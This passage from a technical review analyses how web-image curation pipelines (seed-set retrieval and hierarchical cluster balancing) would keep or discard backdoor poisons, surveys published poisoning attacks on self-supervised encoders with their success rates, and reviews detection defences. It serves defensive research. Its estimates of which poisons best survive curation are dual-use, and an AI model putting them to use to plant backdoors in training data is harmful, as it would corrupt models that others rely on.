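| 1,000 | 986 | 660 |

In practice, the method works better than the bottom row suggests. Vo and colleagues matched their clusters to the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that plain k-means broke large classes into many clusters of similar size, while the four-level version formed fewer, larger clusters that were spread more evenly across the classes. The bottom row may understate the method's performance because the embeddings vary in far fewer independent directions than they have dimensions, or because the formula is inaccurate for clusters this small.

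The choice of starting centres also affects which images gain share. Vo and colleagues use k-means++, which picks centres one at a time, with the chance of picking a point proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centre already picked. Isolated points are therefore more likely to become centres. If the starting centres were instead 10 million images picked at random from the 743 million, a group of ten poisons would have only a 13 percent chance of containing one. K-means++ raises that chance for poisons that lie far from everything else, which probably makes them more likely to end up in their own cluster.

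A curator could suppress isolated groups by going back to random starts, but the encoder would be less accurate. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong, accuracy fell from 66.4 to 47.7 percent with random starts, barely above the 46.9 percent for the raw pool.

Other developers have since adopted the method. *SigLino* (2025) describes a tree with 20 million leaf clusters that reduces 2.3 billion images to 200 million, so the amplification factor is at most 11.5.

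### How many images each cluster contributes

Once the tree exists, the software needs a quota. Let M be the target size of the corpus, as before, and s_j the number of images in cluster j. The software looks for the whole number n that minimises

|M − Σ min(n, s_j)|

It then takes n images from every cluster that has at least n, and all the images from every smaller one.

Suppose a pool of 1,000 images falls into five clusters, two of which have only 40 and 10 images, and the target is 200 images. The best cap n on images per cluster is 50, because 50 + 50 + 50 + 40 + 10 = 200.

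| Images in the cluster | Images taken | Survival rate | Share of the pool | Share of the corpus | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50 | 8.3% | 60% | 25% | 0.42 |
| 250 | 50 | 20% | 25% | 25% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 10% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 40 | 40 | 100% | 4% | 20% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 1% | 5% | 5.0 |

When cluster balancing selects 200 of 1,000 images, ten poisons that make up the smallest cluster are all kept, and their share rises from 1 to 5 percent, the maximum possible for a selection of that size. If they are instead scattered through the largest cluster, an average of 0.83 are kept and their share falls to about 0.4 percent.

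A cluster of 250 poisons shrinks to its quota of 50, and its share stays at 25 percent. If the cluster held only 50 poisons, all 50 would survive, so the extra 200 add no survivors. But the quota applies to each cluster separately, so poisons spread across several clusters are sampled under several quotas.

In general, a cluster keeps its share when its size is n times the ratio of pool size to corpus size, here 50 × 5 = 250. Clusters smaller than this gain share, and larger ones lose it.

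### Quotas inside a large cluster

Vo and colleagues compare two ways of filling a top-level cluster's quota. Flat sampling draws images at random from the whole cluster. Hierarchical sampling, their default, applies the quota rule again at each lower level until it reaches the leaves.

Suppose the cluster of 600 consists of subclusters of 400, 150, 40 and 10 images, and all the images in the smallest subcluster are poisons. The quota of 50 is now the target. With n = 13 the rule takes 13 + 13 + 13 + 10 = 49 images, and with n = 14 it would take 52, so it uses n = 13. This keeps all ten poisons, whereas flat sampling would keep 0.83 of them on average, with a 58 percent chance of keeping at least one. For the same top-level cluster, the poisons' share of the final corpus is therefore about 5 percent under hierarchical sampling and 0.4 percent under flat sampling.

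The fiftieth image is missing because of rounding. *IronViT* uses the same method, and its software assigns each leftover place to a randomly chosen subcluster that still has unselected images.

Flat sampling would thus thin out small groups of poisons inside large subjects, but it also thins out small groups of useful images. On a test of finding photographs of the same Oxford landmark, the encoder scored 32.1 with hierarchical sampling and 18.3 with flat sampling. On other tests, the scores differed by 0.3 to 1.8 points.

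### Nine clusters of bedrooms and buildings

Vo and colleagues report that nine of their 50 largest clusters showed bedrooms, other indoor scenes or buildings. These nine clusters held more than 35 million images, about 5 percent of the pool. Hierarchical sampling kept around 600,000 of them, which made up 0.6 percent of the corpus. That is a survival rate of 1.7 percent and an amplification factor of about 0.13. If 1,000 poisons had been scattered evenly among these images, about 17 would have survived.

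Thinning these scenes only slightly lowered the encoder's score on ADE20K, a test of labelling the parts of a scene, from 50.0 with the raw pool to 48.9. An encoder can evidently still learn a good deal about a subject after selection has removed 98 percent of its pictures, so poisons may still have an effect even when their amplification factor is low.

The case also gives a rough estimate of the quota n, which was about 67,000 images if the nine clusters were top-level and each filled its quota. At most 1,500 clusters could have filled a quota of that size in a corpus of 100 million images. The other 8,500 or more top-level clusters must have been smaller than the quota, so the rule would have kept all their images. Clusters of up to about 500,000 images would have gained share.

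These figures are calculated from rounded numbers, but they suggest that the rule keeps large parts of the pool intact. A poison in any of those 8,500 clusters would survive, even if it were a single odd image among other odd ones. Unlike seed-set retrieval, cluster balancing tends to keep unusual images in sparse parts of the pool.

### Whether poisons form their own cluster

The worked example put ten poisons in a cluster by themselves. In a real pool, that depends mainly on the leaf level, where Vo and colleagues ran k-means without resampling. The merging of rare groups in the example on the line can therefore happen there too. Merging a group of a images with a group of b images whose centroid lies at distance D raises the distortion by

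ab/(a + b) × D²

For the two pairs at 2 and 3, this gives 2 × 2/4 × 1² = 1, the increase in squared error found above. For ten poisons and 64 ordinary images, it gives 8.6 D². K-means tends to keep the poisons separate only if this increase exceeds the reduction in squared error from placing a centroid elsewhere. Distance matters more than the number of poisons, because doubling D quadruples the increase while doubling the number of poisons less than doubles it. How far a trigger moves an image depends on the curation encoder.

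If the poisons fall into a leaf with other images, they are sampled at the same rate as those images. The 10 million leaves supply 100 million images, so the average leaf contributes 10 of its 74. If such a leaf held ten poisons, an average of 1.35 would be kept, so their share would not change.

Some pipelines make small groups less likely to have their own cluster. *SigLino* and *IronViT* describe saving computing time by finding the leaf centroids from only part of the pool, then assigning the remaining images to the nearest centroid. If that part contains few of the poisons, the poisons will probably end up in a cluster formed by other images.

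*IronViT* also describes a step that removes near-duplicates from tight groups. Before balancing, the software sorts each cluster's images by distance from the centroid, farthest first, and removes every image whose cosine similarity to an earlier one is above 0.85. If ten poisons in one cluster are all that similar to each other, at most one remains. About 81 percent of all images survive this step, so the group's share falls roughly eightfold or more. Poisons that share a trigger but otherwise look different may have similarities below 0.85, in which case the step would not remove them.

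Van Assel and Balestriero (2024), in *A Graph Matching Approach to Balanced Data Sub-Sampling for Self-Supervised Learning*, propose an alternative to clustering that looks for a subset whose images are as dissimilar as possible. It should select only a few members of a tight group, whereas the quota rule keeps a small cluster whole. They tested the method on small datasets, without poisons.

### Which images the software takes from a leaf

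When a leaf has more images than its quota, the software must choose among them. Vo and colleagues tried choosing at random, choosing the images closest to the centroid, and choosing those furthest from it. The scores below are accuracies in percent, except in the last column, which measures how well the encoder ranks pictures of the same landmark.

| Training data | ImageNet-A | iNaturalist 2021 | Oxford landmarks |
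|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 46.9 | 73.8 | 14.3 |
| Random images | 66.4 | 82.3 | 32.1 |
| Closest images | 64.3 | 81.6 | 29.2 |
| Furthest images | 54.3 | 76.4 | 16.4 |

Random choice worked best, and choosing the closest images came second. The two methods can have very different results for poisons. Suppose a leaf contains 64 ordinary images, each at a distance of 1 from their common average, in directions nearly at right angles to each other. It also contains ten poisons with almost identical embeddings, each at a distance of 1 from that average. Because the poisons all pull the centroid in the same direction, while the ordinary images pull it in many, it moves 10/74, or 0.14, towards the poisons. They are then 0.86 from the centroid, while a typical ordinary image is 1.01 away.

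With a quota of ten, choosing the images closest to the leaf's center keeps all ten poisons. Choosing the furthest keeps none, and choosing at random keeps 1.35 on average. This is a constructed case, and the results would differ for a tight group near the edge of its leaf. But it shows that even poisons without their own cluster can gain share if the software picks the most central images.

In *MarineSet*, Hummel, Bhulai and colleagues (2026) used the same tree and quota rule to select underwater sound recordings, and took the ones closest to the centroids. A tight group of recordings could gain share this way, as a tight group of images would.

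Random choice also has some support from work on text. *Diversify and Conquer* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) selected 10,000 of 196,000 examples for training a language model. Choosing at random within k-means clusters gave an average test score of 45.2, compared with 44.6 for choosing the examples closest to the centroids and 43.8 for sampling at random from the whole set. A curator who chooses at random within leaves therefore avoids favouring central groups and, on this evidence, loses no accuracy.

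### What happens to a tight group of poisons

Whether a tight group gains share depends on its size and how separate it is from other images. A small, separate group gains share, up to the ceiling, while a large one can contribute no more than its quota. A group that is clustered with images of a common subject loses share along with them. The table applies the quota estimated from the bedroom clusters to the 100M-image corpus.

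| Where the poisons are | Survival rate | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| Any top-level cluster of up to 67,000 images | 100% | 7.4 |
| Scattered through a top-level cluster of 500,000 | 13% | 1.0 |
| Scattered through the bedroom and building clusters | 1.7% | 0.13 |
| Ten poisons filling one leaf within the bedroom and building clusters | 10–20% | 0.7–1.5 |

The last row differs from the worked example, in which hierarchical sampling kept the whole subgroup. At 74 images per leaf, the bedroom and building clusters would have about 470,000 leaves for 600,000 places in the sample. If those places are spread evenly, each leaf contributes one or two images, however many it holds. A leaf full of poisons still does much better than scattered poisons, but its share stays roughly the same as in the pool. It would do better in a branch with few other leaves.

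Only the bedroom figures are measured. The other rows follow from the published rule and the estimated quota. The closest measured comparison is k-Center Greedy, the even-coverage rule that Zhao and Wressnegger tested. It repeatedly adds the image farthest from all those already chosen, which favors isolated images. Cluster balancing only gives isolated images a quota, so its effect may be weaker.

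A cluster's quota also does not depend on what the cluster contains. Vo and colleagues list as a limitation that their method does not consider the quality of individual images. Yu and colleagues found that some clusters in their text data consisted mostly of low-quality examples. They trained a model in several rounds, scored its answers, and took fewer examples from clusters with poor scores. A similar adjustment could reduce the quota of a cluster of broken or meaningless images, but it would be less useful against poisons that look like good photographs.

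### Gains in share and gains in number

Cluster balancing raises the share of rare concepts in the dataset without adding images of them. In the worked example, there are still just ten poisons after selection. Researchers often describe the method as upsampling, which is accurate only for the share. *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining* (2026), for example, describes it as "effectively upsampling rare concepts".

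Because the rule never repeats an image, it often cannot make the clusters equal. Chen, Vincent-Cuaz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Automatic Data Curation for Vision Foundation Models in Digital Pathology*, applied it to 350 million small pictures cut from microscope slides of human tissue. They built one tree with 62 top-level clusters and another with 2,048. Every subset with more than 1 percent of the data remained significantly imbalanced, because the smallest clusters ran out of images while larger ones still had more. The subset would keep every poison in one of those exhausted clusters. If it held 10 percent of the data, the poisons' share would be ten times what it was in the pool, though their cluster would still be smaller than most others.

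Selecting a balanced subset did not by itself improve the encoder. On tests with small regions of tissue, the encoder scored an average of 79.8 percent when trained on a 10 percent subset and 79.9 percent when trained on the full dataset. The score rose to 82.0 percent when Chen and colleagues also filled each training batch of 2,048 pictures from the subset equally across all 62 clusters, with about 33 from each.

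Those batches upsample small clusters, so the encoder trains on each of their pictures more often than on each picture from a large cluster. Over the whole training run, each cluster fills about 5.6 million places in the batches. If a cluster has 56,000 pictures, the encoder trains on each of them about 100 times, compared with an average of 10 for the subset. Poisons in such a cluster would gain a further factor of ten, which the amplification factor of the corpus does not include.

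Repetition can also harm a model when there are no poisons. *Balanced Data Sampling for Language Model Training with Clustering* (2024) reports that repeating text from very small clusters made the model overfit those clusters and perform worse overall.

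## Where published image poisons fall in these pipelines

How the selection pipeline treats a poisoned image depends on the embedding the curation encoder gives it. Published poisons for encoders trained on images alone come in three kinds: photographs of one category with a mark added, composites that join a picture of that category to other content, and photographs with a computed pattern added.

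In all the experiments below, the researchers put the poisons into the training set without a selection step, so the results show only what poisons do once they are in a corpus. This section infers, from how the images are made, where the poisons would fall during retrieval or balancing.

All three kinds contain the target category, which is the wrong answer the attacker wants the model to give. Carlini and Terzis could name this category in captions, but without captions the image itself has to connect the trigger to it. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) tested poisons without this connection by adding the trigger to about 6,500 random images, 5 percent of a dataset. Accuracy on test images with the trigger was only about 5 points lower than a clean encoder's. They attribute the weak effect to the trigger appearing on so many categories.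 A curator can therefore expect image-only poisons to show a particular subject, which makes their position easier to predict.

### Marked photographs

Saha and colleagues also designed the standard experiment. They used ImageNet-100, which consists of 100 ImageNet classes with about 1,300 photographs each, and pasted a small coloured square onto half the photographs of one class. This gave about 650 poisons, or 0.5 percent of the dataset. They trained an encoder on this dataset, then trained a simple classifier on the encoder's embeddings of clean labelled images, and tested the classifier on 5,000 photographs with the square added. The table gives averages over ten target classes. Like DINOv2, the three training methods optimise the encoder to give similar embeddings to different crops of an image.

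| Training method | Marked photographs wrongly put in the target class, clean encoder | The same, poisoned encoder | Accuracy without the mark, clean encoder | The same, poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 60.0% | 61.6% |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 59.0% | 60.1% |

With BYOL, the count ranged from 289 for vacuum cleaners to 3,682 for gas masks, but each class had its own trigger, so the difference may be due to the trigger rather than the category. A masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image instead of comparing crops, put only 82 marked photographs in the target class, compared with 13 for a clean autoencoder. With MoCo v2, the average rose to 1,683 when 1 percent of the images were poisons, and the effect almost vanished at 0.05 percent, or about 65 poisons.

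*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the square with a faint, regular colour pattern that people do not notice. With 1 percent poisons, 62 to 85 percent of marked CIFAR-10 images were classified as the target class, depending on the training method. On a reduced-resolution ImageNet-100, 20 to 39 percent were. Accuracy on clean images was about 80 percent on CIFAR-10 and 40 to 46 percent on ImageNet-100, and it hardly changed as the share of poisons rose from 0.1 to 1 percent.

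The attack's success also depended on which photographs carried the pattern. In one CIFAR-10 test, with the same number of poisons each time, the success rate was 85 percent for randomly chosen photographs, 57 percent for those nearest the middle of the class, and 31 percent for those nearest the centres of separate clusters. On CIFAR-100, photographs nearest the middle did better than random ones, at 78 against 69 percent. The attacker chose the photographs in these tests, but selection software also affects which poisons remain, so two corpora with equally many surviving poisons could produce backdoors of different strength.

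### Composites and computed patterns

Composites exploit the way training crops images. If one crop shows the left half of a picture and another shows the right half, training pulls the embeddings of the two halves together. *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) uses this effect without a trigger, to make a model misclassify clean images the attacker chose in advance. *CorruptEncoder* (2022) places an object from the target category and a trigger on an unrelated background. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) joins a whole picture of the target category to a picture of something else with the trigger added.

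The third kind of poison uses an optimized trigger because simple triggers can fail during training. *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* (2024) argues that cropping and other alterations damage a trigger during training, and that training also spreads images apart, which can break the link between trigger and category. The method simulates this training and adjusts the trigger until it survives.

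In the most recent comparison, *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked whether a dataset's owner could plant such images as a watermark and later prove that someone had trained a model on the dataset. They first re-tested six attacks with four training methods. In the table, success means the classifier puts a marked test image in the target class, and each range covers results from the four training methods.

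| Poison | ImageNet-100, about 650 poisons (Chen, Gui and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 1% poisons (Dai and colleagues) | ImageNet-100 (Dai and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible square | 34–70% | 13–39% | near chance |
| Faint colour pattern | 0–5% | 10–98% | near chance |
| *PoisonedEncoder* composites | – | near chance | – |
| *CorruptEncoder* composites | 20–55% | near chance | – |
| Noisy Alignment composites | 65–97% | 88–100% | 85–100% |
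| Computed pattern | 32–78% | 91–93% | about 80% |

Most of the attacks barely changed accuracy on clean images. In Dai and colleagues' tests, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of a clean encoder's, except that one method lost 4 points on ImageNet-100 with the visible square.

The two teams disagree about the square, probably because of its size. Chen, Gui and colleagues enlarged it to 50 by 50 pixels for ImageNet-100, about 5 percent of the picture. Dai and colleagues kept it at a fixed size in pixels, so it covered much less of a large photograph than of a small one. The faint pattern is sensitive to blurring, a common alteration during training. When Chen, Gui and colleagues left blurring out, its success on CIFAR-10 rose from 11–22 percent to 40–81 percent. (They describe their 2,500 CIFAR-10 poisons as 0.5 percent of the data, but 2,500 of 50,000 is 5 percent.)

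Dai and colleagues attribute the failure of the *PoisonedEncoder* and *CorruptEncoder* composites to clean pictures of the target category. Both attacks assume the training data has no such pictures, so the model can learn the category from the poisons alone. In this test the target was trucks, and thousands of clean truck pictures interfered. *PoisonedEncoder* was also designed for a goal that a test with triggers does not measure.

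If this explanation is right, seed-set retrieval could weaken such attacks even when it keeps the poisons, because a corpus with ImageNet as a seed set contains clean pictures of nearly every ImageNet category, usually thousands of each. This is an inference, and *CorruptEncoder* still seems to work in some cases, given the 20–55 percent in the table.

### How far poisons differ from clean pictures

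Dai and colleagues took two measurements that help predict where poisons land. The first is DreamSim, a distance between images that is meant to match human judgements of similarity and is 0 for identical pictures. The second is how much more similar the embeddings of different pictures become when all of them carry the trigger. They took the second measurement both for encoders trained on the poisons and for encoders trained on other data, whose situation is closer to that of a curation encoder. These are the figures for ImageNet-100.

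| Poison | DreamSim distance from the clean original | Rise in cosine similarity, encoders trained on other data | Rise in cosine similarity, encoders trained on the poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible square | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Faint colour pattern | 0.002 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00 |
| Computed pattern | 0.14 | 0.01–0.12 | 0.11–0.24 |
| Noisy Alignment composites | 0.42 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.14–0.60 |

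A small or faint mark hardly brings the pictures together in an encoder that never trained on it. But the square here was the small version. On CIFAR-10, where it covers more of the picture, its DreamSim distance was 0.29 and the rise in encoders trained on other data was 0.02 to 0.06. All these encoders are also much smaller than the ones developers use for curation.

### Where marked photographs would land

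Li and colleagues explain their attack with a simple model, in which the embedding of a marked picture is a mixture of the clean picture's embedding f(x) and the trigger's embedding f(r):

f(poison) = (1 − a) f(x) + a f(r)

The number a measures how strongly the encoder responds to the mark. They use the model to explain training, but it can also illustrate selection. Suppose all the embeddings on the right have length 1, photographs of one category have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, and the trigger's embedding is at right angles to all of them.

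| a | Similarity of a poison to a seed photograph of its category | Similarity of two poisons to each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

If the curation encoder barely responds to a trigger, the poisons stay among clean pictures of their category. If it responds strongly, they move away from the seeds and closer to each other. Retrieval in DINOv2's pipeline would then be more likely to drop them, while cluster balancing in DINOv3's would be more likely to give them a cluster of their own, which could increase their chance of being selected.

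The measurements above suggest that a is low for faint patterns and small squares. These poisons should then survive at about the same rate as clean pictures of their subject, and that rate depends mainly on how common the subject is. The table applies the earlier estimates for both rules to a standard set of 650 poisons. No one has measured these survival counts.

| Subject of the poisons | Rule | Survivors out of 650 |
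|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k class with a million pictures in the pool | Seed-set retrieval | 27 |
| ImageNet-1k class with up to 41,000 pictures in the pool | Seed-set retrieval | 650 |
| Thinned as heavily as the bedroom and building clusters | Cluster balancing | 11 |
| In a top-level cluster of up to 67,000 images | Cluster balancing | 650 |

Saha and colleagues' targets included Rottweilers, tabby cats, gas masks and pirate ships. Dogs are among the dominant subjects in web data, so both rules would probably thin out the Rottweiler poisons. Gas masks are presumably rarer, so more of those poisons might survive.

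A curator who tests a pipeline with these published poisons could easily overestimate how well poisons survive it. These poisons are edited ImageNet photographs, and the unedited versions are seeds. Each poison would probably be one of the closest matches to its original, so retrieval would select it when it might not select a marked photograph from elsewhere.

### Where composites would land

Composites are harder to place because the curation encoder may respond to the object, the other content or both. For example, an image of a fox pasted onto a bedroom photograph competes for places with other fox photographs if the encoder responds mainly to the fox. If it responds mainly to the room, the image competes with bedroom photographs, which cluster balancing thins out heavily.

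If the embedding mixes the two subjects equally, it matches neither well. In the model above, its similarity to fox seeds falls from 0.5 to 0.35, the same as for a marked photograph with a = 0.5. Clean fox photographs would usually outrank the poison under the neighbour rule, but it could still be selected through an isolated seed with few good matches, or through the cluster rule.

With cluster balancing, how many composites survive depends on how varied they are. Poisons with many different backgrounds may scatter over many clusters, and those in small clusters would all survive. Pictures joined side by side might instead cluster with the collages and before-and-after pictures common on the web, and would then survive at the same rate as that group. This is inferred from how the images are made, and researchers could test it by embedding a few hundred composites with a curation encoder.

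Near-copy removal may catch more composites than marked photographs, because the copy detector might link composites if many of them contain the same object or picture. Indirect links count too, so if composite A shares its left half with B, and B shares its right half with C, DINOv2's first pass could keep only one of the three. How often this happens depends on how much the composites reuse and how large the shared part is.

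### Where computed patterns would land

A computed pattern may affect an encoder that never trained on the poisons. Chen, Gui and colleagues found that clean encoders put 80 to 90 percent of the marked CIFAR-10 images in the target class, because the pattern contains features of that class. After they corrected for this, the attack's measured success rate fell from about 99 percent to 9–18 percent on CIFAR-10, and from 32–78 percent to 23–47 percent on ImageNet-100. The same effect may explain part of the high success rate that Dai and colleagues report.

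This suggests that the pattern could also pull an image towards the target category in the curation encoder. If so, retrieval would favour these poisons over faintly marked photographs, and perhaps over clean pictures of the same subject. In cluster balancing, they would probably fall within the category rather than in a remote group. They might still form a tight leaf there, since the pattern raised similarities by up to 0.12 in encoders trained on other data. But the researchers computed the patterns with small encoders, and a much larger curation encoder may respond differently.

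### What the missing selection step means for the results

All the poisons reach the training set in these experiments, a survival rate of 100 percent. The experiments may therefore overstate the risk to a curated corpus, since both selection rules discard most of the pool.

Retrieval also makes it hard to reach the poison shares used in laboratory experiments. In LVD-142M, a 0.5 percent share would be about 710,000 poisons, but the seeds of an average ImageNet-1k class retrieve only about 41,000 images. If all of these were poisons, they would make up 0.03 percent of the corpus, though other seeds could retrieve more. On ImageNet-100, Saha and colleagues' attack had almost no effect at 0.05 percent. But that was only 65 poisons, and it is unclear whether 41,000 poisons would also have little effect at 0.03 percent.

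The experiments may also understate the risk. Most of them target ImageNet classes, and retrieval reserves places for those subjects. A curator who assumes that poisons survive at the pool's average rate could be far too optimistic, because all the pictures of a less common subject may survive.

The first argument is more convincing about the number of poisons. Unless the corpus repeats images, an experiment in which every poison survives is already the worst case for a given set of poisons. The second argument is a good reason not to treat selection as a defence. Before relying on selection, a curator needs to know what fraction of pictures from likely target categories survive it.

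### Poisons that change the clusters

So far, the curation encoder has been fixed, and poisons have differed only in their position in its embedding space. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) studied networks that learn embeddings and clusters together from the same images in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*. They added triggers to part of the training data, using a different trigger for each class, and then tested the network on images that carried the wrong class's trigger. The table gives the percentage of images in the correct cluster when 10 percent of the training images were poisons.

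| Dataset | Clean network, unmarked images | Clean network, marked images | Poisoned network, unmarked images | Poisoned network, marked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 89.5 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet-Dogs | 36.6 | 36.5 | 25.1 | 10.1 |
| STL-10 | 74.8 | 74.5 | 76.5 | 10.4 |

The triggers hardly changed the clusters of a clean network, but they caused large errors in a network trained on poisons. When Zhou and colleagues poisoned only one class of ImageNet-10, accuracy on marked images fell less, to 80.5 percent.

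The published curation pipelines run k-means on embeddings from an already trained encoder. Poisons in the pool can move the centroids but cannot change how the encoder embeds an image. The clean network is therefore the closer comparison, and its results suggest that these marks would leave most images grouped with their original subject. But those results involved only 10 or 15 broad clusters. With 10 million leaf clusters, a much smaller shift could move an image to a different leaf.

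The poisoned network is the better comparison if the curation encoder has trained on similar poisons. This could happen, since Siméoni and colleagues curated DINOv3's data with DINOv2, which had trained on web images. Such an encoder might place images with the trigger in one region of the embedding space, whatever their subject. Zhou and colleagues do not test this case, and they used a far higher share of poisons than a web corpus is likely to contain.

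## The encoder that decides which images are similar

Seed-set retrieval and cluster balancing compare only embeddings, so how likely they are to keep a poisoned image depends on how far the poison's mark moves the image in the curation encoder's space. A pattern that nobody would notice may change the embedding much more than a square that anyone would notice.

Vo and colleagues state the corresponding condition for cluster balancing, which is that sampling evenly from the embedding space balances subjects only if images with similar meanings lie close together. Marked images break this condition if they form a group apart from all other images.

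### What a mark can do to an embedding

The curation encoder may ignore the mark and embed the poison like its clean original. Alternatively, the mark may push the embedding away from the seeds, or it may dominate the embedding so that marked images lie close together whatever they show.

In the mixture model of Li and colleagues, a is the weight of the mark in the embedding. As a rough illustration, suppose a clean photograph has a similarity of 0.8 to a seed, photographs of its category have a similarity of 0.5 to each other, and the mark's embedding is at right angles to all of them. The last image in the seed's list has a similarity to the seed of 0.79 if the web has many pictures of the subject, and 0.6 if it has few.

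| a | Similarity of the marked photograph to the seed | Common subject, cut-off 0.79 | Uncommon subject, cut-off 0.6 | Squared distance between the averages of marked and clean photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | Kept | Kept | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.795 | Kept | Kept | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.776 | Dropped | Kept | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.566 | Dropped | Dropped | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.088 | Dropped | Dropped | 1.38 |

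The last column matters for balancing. Clean photographs in this example have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean. At a = 0.2, the mark shifts the group by only 0.06, so k-means will probably split the photographs by other differences and leave the marked ones scattered across clusters. At a = 0.9, the marked photographs are far from the clean ones and almost identical to each other, with a similarity of 0.99.

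Even a weak response to the mark can therefore keep a poison from being retrieved, although it is far too weak to affect balancing. This applies to common subjects, where many clean images are almost equally similar to the seed. A mark that moved the embedding slightly towards the seed would make retrieval more likely.

The next table applies the published selection rules to each case.

| Effect of the mark | Seed-set retrieval | Cluster balancing |
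|---|---|---|
| None | The poison survives at the same rate as clean pictures of its subject | The poison survives at the same rate as the other images in its cluster |
| Pushes the embedding away from the seeds | Retrieval usually drops the poison, unless it is a good match for an isolated seed | The poison may land in a sparse region, where small clusters keep all their images |
| Dominates the embedding | Retrieval drops the group unless some seeds resemble the mark | The group forms its own cluster and keeps all its images up to the quota |

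### How clean encoders embed marked images

Dai and colleagues found that adding small squares or faint patterns to images barely increased their similarity in small encoders that had never trained on those marks. For larger encoders, the evidence comes from defences that compare a suspect encoder with a clean reference encoder.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) base *The Platonic Defense* on the observation that separately trained encoders tend to agree on which images are neighbours. They measured 30 to 100 times as much agreement between trained encoders as between untrained networks of the same designs. Their defence flags an image if the suspect encoder's embedding does not fit the reference encoders' embeddings of the same image. It can also repair the embedding, using a network that estimates the correct one from the reference embeddings.

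The references were DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, an encoder trained on images with captions. Chen, Dong and colleagues tested the defence on encoders carrying seven different backdoors, using the 1,000 ImageNet-1k classes. Without the defence, 0.60 percent of triggered images were classified correctly and 99.18 percent were assigned to the attacker's target class. After repair, 66.49 percent were classified correctly and 3.43 percent were assigned to the target class. Accuracy on clean images was 77.47 percent.

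The backdoored embeddings contained almost no usable information about the true subject, so the repair network must have got it from the references, DINOv2 and SigLIP 2. Together, these encoders still captured the true content of most triggered images, which is good evidence that these marks do not dominate the embeddings of large clean encoders.

It is weaker evidence that the marks have little effect on the encoders' embeddings. An image's embedding can move far without changing the image's class, but a much smaller move can remove the image from a crowded seed list. The 11-point gap between triggered and clean images may come partly from marks that shifted the reference embeddings, although imperfect repair could also explain it.

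*DEFUSE* instead uses a reference encoder to compare each image with a picture that a generator makes from the suspect encoder's embedding of it. If the suspect encoder embeds a triggered image of a dog as a banana, the generator draws a banana and the similarity is low. The test score is the chance that a random triggered image is rated more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. With DINOv2 as the reference, the score was 0.997 for a visible patch and 0.902 for the faint colour pattern.

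These scores are weaker evidence about DINOv2 than the repaired embeddings are, because the similarity would also be low if the mark had shifted DINOv2's embedding of the original picture to an unusual position. A separate analysis of 150,000 images weakly suggests that DINOv2 is not very sensitive to fine texture. Simple image statistics, such as contrast and texture, explained 50 percent of the variation in pixel error between originals and reconstructions, but only 7 percent of the variation in DINOv2 similarity.

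Most of these marks were not designed to affect the reference encoder. When *DEFUSE* tested small pixel changes computed to fool its comparison, the detection score dropped to 0.78. Adding random noise to the images brought it back to 0.90. A curator therefore cannot assume that a clean encoder ignores every faint change, especially if its weights are public, as DINOv2's are.

### Poison detectors that use a second encoder

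Gupta and Passerone built their Poisoned Data Detector from 500 normal and 500 altered ImageNet photographs of ten classes. The attack used to alter the photographs repeatedly changes the pixels in whatever direction increases a classifier's error, here by up to 0.1 per pixel value. The classifier was 100 percent accurate on the normal photographs and 9.2 percent accurate on the altered ones.

The embeddings come from ImageBind, a model with 1.2 billion parameters that places images, text and sound in one embedding space. Gupta and Passerone trained four kinds of classifier on 10 to 50 percent of the 1,000 images and tested them on the rest. The best was a support vector machine, which finds a boundary between two sets of points. It made no errors, even when trained on 100 images.

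The full evaluation used 176,200 images: 26,000 from ImageNet, 150,000 of faces, and 200 altered with two other attacks. The support vector machine performed best on the ImageNet and face images. The detectors did worse on images from an attack that searches for the smallest change that will fool a classifier.

Another of the four classifiers, which labels an image by a vote of its five nearest training images, is more informative about curation. With 100 training images, roughly five normal and five altered per class, it was right 96.67 percent of the time. If ImageBind had embedded the images by subject alone, the neighbours would have been an even mix of normal and altered images, and the classifier would have done little better than guessing. The alterations must therefore have changed which images were neighbours. This suggests that cluster balancing with such an encoder could separate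 strongly altered images from clean ones of the same subject.

Gupta and Passerone did not run retrieval or balancing, so their study does not show how many backdoor poisons survive curation. Their altered images also contain no trigger for a model to learn. The alteration covers the whole picture, whereas a small square trigger leaves most pixels unchanged, so results for one kind of image may not carry over to the other. In tests by Chen, Dong and colleagues, the average detection score was 0.94 for backdoors and 0.76 for images altered to cause errors.

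Altered images also made up half of the study's ImageNet images, while poisons in a web pool would be very rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 clean images would flag about 744,000 clean images in a pool of 744 million.

*DEFUSE* does report how many backdoor poisons a filter removed. In this test, 1 percent of the training images were poisons, and each detector could discard at most 10 percent of the data. The results for photographs marked with a visible patch were as follows.

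| Filter | Poisons found | Success rate of the backdoor | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.2% | 65.1% |
| *DEFUSE* | 43.8% | 49.1% | 65.9% |
| *DEFUSE* with an added classifier | 99.8% | 0.1% | 65.8% |

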